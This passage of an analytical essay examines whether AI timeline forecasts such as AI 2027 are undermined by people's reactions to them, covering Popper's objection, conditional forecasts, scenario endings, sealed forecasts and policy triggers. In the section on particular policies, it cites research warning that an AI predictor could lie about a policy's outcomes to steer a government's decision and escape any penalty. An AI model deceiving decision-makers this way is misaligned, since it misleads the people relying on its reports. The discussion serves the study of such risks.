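A forecast's effects on timing can also cancel out. If the same forecast led investors to buy the extra 10% and a worried company to delay its training by six weeks, the milestone might arrive on almost the same day as it would have without the forecast. Someone looking only at the date would conclude that the forecast had no effect, even though it had changed how much companies spent and how carefully they worked.

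Researchers could learn more by studying decisions instead of dates. They could show a new forecast to randomly chosen investors or officials and compare their decisions with those of others who had not seen it. When companies approve a data centre or a pause, they could also record which forecasts they used, before anyone knows how the decision will turn out.

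## Does this influence make fixed-sequence forecasts unreliable?

If forecasts can change AI development, a critic can argue against trusting them as follows:

1. Public forecasts change what the people who build and govern AI do.
2. Nobody knows how large this effect is, or whether it brings milestones forward or delays them.
3. Therefore nobody should trust a published sequence of dates.

The conclusion can be that no reliable forecast of this kind is possible or, more weakly, that the dates are more uncertain than the forecasters state.

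### Testing the argument

Expectations about AI change what people do. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. But the signatories could see their own companies' progress, so they might have written the same letter even if nobody had published AI 2027. The critic has to show that publishing a particular forecast changes what people do, and there is much less evidence for that.

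The direction of the effect is unclear, as the critic says. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform, warns that forecasts could be self-defeating, or self-fulfilling if a gloomy one causes panic or resignation.

The size of the effect is also unknown, but it has limits. Anthropic delayed its next base model by six weeks. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Dario Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk. The most ambitious detailed plan, discussed below, would delay superintelligence by ten years.

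These possibilities have very different effects on a forecast. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the automated coder was about three and a quarter years wide. If reactions to forecasts add an independent error with a standard deviation of six months, and all the errors are normally distributed, the interval grows to three and a half years. With a standard deviation of two years, it grows to about six years. A possible ten-year delay would split the forecast into two clusters of dates.

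This influence doesn't necessarily make fixed-sequence forecasts unreliable. A forecast can remain correct after people react to it, as the fixed-point result shows, and their reactions can even make it more accurate. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies and governments can use a shared forecast to coordinate their plans. Uncertainty about how people will react is a reason to widen the range of dates, just as uncertainty about the supply of chips is.

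The weak conclusion does follow, at least for forecasts that leave out people's reactions. How much it matters depends mostly on the chance of a long pause.

### Popper on predicting knowledge

Karl Popper had a separate objection, which would apply even if nobody read forecasts. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict this growth, mainly because we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

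The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age man who predicts the invention of the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the man describes its rim, spokes and hub, and realizes he has just invented it.

One reply is that people can predict what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. The Stone Age man could have predicted that people would find a better way to move heavy loads. Forecasters similarly define the automated coder by what a company could do with it, not by its algorithms. They also give probabilities, whereas Popper was mainly attacking claims to know where history must lead.

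Forecasters can also point to steady trends, such as the growth of the time horizon. But Popper argued that a trend, unlike a law, lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and that people who forget this fail to imagine those conditions changing. This is a fair warning about any forecast that extends a trend for several years.

Sarma and colleagues' ratings of the evidence partly fit Popper's argument. They rate the robustness of trends in computing power and investment as high, that of scaling laws (the regular relationship between a model's size, data and performance) as medium, and that of specific dates for AGI as low. Researchers can count chips without predicting a discovery, but a date for AGI may depend on several discoveries. However, the ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they have been.

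Popper's objection is strongest against the later steps of AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for how long human researchers would need to complete the last step ran from 2.4 years to a million years, because nobody knows which ideas are missing. Sarma and colleagues describe a particularly strong form of this doubt, in which today's kind of AI can neither become AGI nor invent the kind that could. People would then have to make the breakthrough themselves, and the feedback loop would be delayed until they did.

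Popper accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. His objection therefore does not rule out the conditional forecasts that the AI Futures Project now makes.

### Order, first date and gaps

The order of the milestones is the part least exposed to people's reactions, since some of it follows from definitions or technical needs.

But companies also choose what to automate first. An executive who reads AI 2027 might put more effort into automating AI research, because the company that does so in the story pulls ahead. This would make the assumed order more likely. A government might instead restrict that step. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for tools to control the pace of automated AI development. If governments used such tools, AI might outperform experts in most other office jobs before it took over AI research, contrary to the order in AI 2027.

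The first date is more exposed to this influence, but once it is close, a forecast is mostly limited to delaying it. Companies have already ordered many of the chips they will use in 2027, so a forecast published late in 2026 can do little to bring forward a 2027 milestone. But a company can postpone a training run almost at once. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend its delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety.

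The gaps between milestones are the most vulnerable to this influence because they are so short. AI 2027 allows nine months from the superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence, so a six-month pause would make the take-off two-thirds longer. The same pause would hardly matter to a forecast of AGI in 2050.

Some proposed rules would apply at the milestones. According to WSOC-TV, Amodei wants to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. This would add a delay between milestones that depends on progress in safety. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. If governments set such a limit low enough, the last milestone in AI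 2027 might never arrive, even if it were technically possible.

Rules like these would also make milestones harder to measure. A company that has to stop at a threshold has a reason to argue that it hasn't reached it. *Save 2050* describes this danger as a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

### "If nobody deliberately slows down"

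The main defence against the argument is to make the forecast conditional. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that nobody deliberately slows AI development before 2028. If nobody does, the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by then. If somebody does, it has a 10% chance. The overall chance is:

**0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%**

Now suppose the forecast alarms governments and raises the chance of a slowdown from 30% to 50%. The overall chance falls to 35%, but the two conditional forecasts stay at 60% and 10%.

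Conditional forecasts also expose hidden assumptions. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that people disagree about the risks from AI partly because they silently assume different responses from companies and governments. It mentions Stefan Schubert's term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how much society will adapt to a danger.

The drawback is that nobody can score a conditional forecast directly if its condition fails. In the example, the milestone has a 55% chance of not arriving by 2028. In almost half of those cases, somebody has slowed development, so the missed date is not direct evidence of whether 60% was a good estimate.

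Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there is no slowdown. In the same post, they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so they are trying to make their forecast's condition fail. People often predict a disaster in order to prevent it, and doing so isn't dishonest. But if they succeed, their forecast can't be scored, and critics may say that the danger was never real.

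The condition can also mean two things. Slowdowns are probably more likely when AI is progressing quickly, because fast progress alarms people. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Fast progress (50% likely) | Slow progress (50% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that nobody slows development | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of the milestone if nobody does | 90% | 30% |

If nobody were able to slow development, the milestone would have a 60% chance, the average of 90% and 30%. But the cases in which nobody chooses to slow down are mostly cases of slow progress. In those cases the milestone arrives only about 51% of the time:

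**(0.5 × 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 0.9 × 30%) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 51%**

The AI Futures Project says it forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, which corresponds to the 60%. Anyone who scores such forecasts only when no slowdown happens is measuring the 51% instead. Over many forecasts, the forecaster would look overconfident despite answering the intended question correctly.

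Forecasters also have to define a slowdown precisely. According to UA.News, Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during its delay, which will make up for some of the lost time. It has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. An observer could call this a slowdown in training, a partial slowdown in research, or neither. A clearer condition would specify the companies, the kind of work and the minimum length of delay.

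The condition "no slowdown" also covers only one kind of reaction to a forecast. If investors read an early forecast and pay for more chips, the milestone may arrive sooner even though nobody has slowed down. A forecaster can add a condition about spending, but each extra condition makes it less likely that all of them will hold, and nobody can score the forecast unless they do.

A forecaster can recover much of what is lost if they publish the chance of a slowdown and separate forecasts with and without one. Readers can then score the 70%, whichever conditional forecast applies, and the overall 45%. Publishing only the 60% leaves out the part of the forecast that people's reactions affect most.

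### Scenarios with more than one ending

Forecasters can also allow for people's reactions by writing several versions of the future. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that they finished the race ending of AI 2027 first, then added a more hopeful ending that started from roughly the same premises. Readers can see that the outcome depends on a choice, so they have less reason to consider disaster inevitable.

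The two endings diverge only in the autumn of 2027, after AI has taken over coding and research. Both therefore have the same dates for the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, although a slowdown could have changed either date. Readers who want an overall forecast also need a probability for each ending.

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which describes its main scenario, Plan A, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In Plan A, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. According to a summary on the Japanese website Timewell, the delay relies on an agreement between the two countries and a system for checking that both keep to it. *AI 2040* also sketches four alternatives: sabotaging China's progress, using some of America's lead to improve safety, racing at full speed,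 and stopping indefinitely.

Popper drew a similar distinction between a typhoon forecast, which lets people take shelter, and an engineer's advice on how to build a shelter that will survive a typhoon. AI 2027 resembles the forecast, and AI 2040 resembles the advice. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on machine-learning predictions that change outcomes, also distinguishes aiming for accuracy from aiming to influence events. AI 2040 is a plan meant to influence events, so it would not be discredited if governments followed it, or be a failed forecast if they ignored it.

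But AI 2040 depends on predictions. *Introducing Plan A* explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when they have a reason to. Those countries might behave differently in reality. The plan's benefit also depends on the forecast of 2030 without a delay.

The length of the delay is just as hard to predict. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter argued that restrictions on large data centres might not be enough, because researchers could discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The possibility of such a discovery raises Popper's problem again. Another commenter replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would make such a discovery unlikely. A third guessed that in many cases heavy restrictions on computing power could by themselves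 cause a delay of 15 to 30 years.

### Questions about particular policies

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different investments, strategies or diplomatic agreements. A government could then compare, for example, the chance of superintelligence by 2030 with and without an agreement with China, which is more useful for a decision than a single date.

But a government can try only one policy at a time, so it never learns what would have happened under the others. This also lets forecasters mislead it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), which studies how to reward AI systems for making predictions, warns that a predictor can influence a decision by lying about what some options would lead to. Suppose a forecaster wants the government to reject the agreement and says it would probably fail. If the government believes this and rejects the agreement, nobody can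 test the claim, so the forecaster faces no penalty.

The proposed remedy is competition in which one predictor gains only what another loses. If a policy makes events easier for everyone to predict, neither predictor gains by steering the government towards it. Competition is less useful if the predictors share mistaken assumptions, since neither can gain by correcting the other. Forecasters of AI timelines could easily share such assumptions because they read much of the same evidence.

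### Sealed forecasts and early indicators

A forecaster can avoid influencing events by keeping a forecast secret until its date has passed. To prove that nobody changed it, the forecaster can publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one word. The forecaster should also announce how many secret forecasts they have made, because otherwise they could make ten with different dates and reveal only the correct one.

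Sealed forecasts would give a cleaner record of how well a forecaster understands AI. But they can't serve as warnings while they are secret, and they don't remove the influence of other people's public forecasts. A good sealed record also wouldn't show that the forecaster's public dates were reliable, since people can react to those.

Early indicators, such as those Lifland and Kokotajlo used to grade AI 2027, give feedback sooner without requiring secrecy. Forecasters can use these grades to correct their dates before the main milestones are due, and critics can check the measurements.

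The grade depends on how the forecasters combine their predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo combined categories of predictions to estimate that progress in 2025 ran at 65% of the predicted pace. Counting each prediction separately gave a median of 84%, although they considered this a worse measure. Using 84% would make the projected date of the superhuman coder about eight months earlier.

Some early indicators, such as spending on data centres, are open to influence. The indicators are also weak evidence about take-off, because a forecaster can be right about 2025 and still misjudge how much faster research goes once AI does it.

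### Planning for a range of dates

Decision-makers can also rely less on any one date. Sarma and colleagues, like the AI 2027 team, compare this to military planning for an attack on Taiwan, which doesn't require planners to agree on how likely an attack is. A plan that works for both 2027 and 2040 is less vulnerable to a forecaster misjudging the technology or people's reactions to the forecast.

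A wide range of dates doesn't determine how much to spend on each possibility, and the earliest dates leave little time to prepare. Sarma and colleagues admit that if AGI arrives within one to four years, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend. They also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s.

They propose that governments decide in advance what would make them reconsider their plans. They suggest two triggers: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Governments would then respond to what AI can do, regardless of the dates forecasters had published.

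Published triggers could also make forecasts more reliable by making people's reactions easier to predict. If a law required a six-month safety review once AI had automated half of a company's research, forecasters could add six months to the gap before the next milestone. They would still have to guess whether the government would enforce the law and whether companies would honestly report how much of their research AI was doing.
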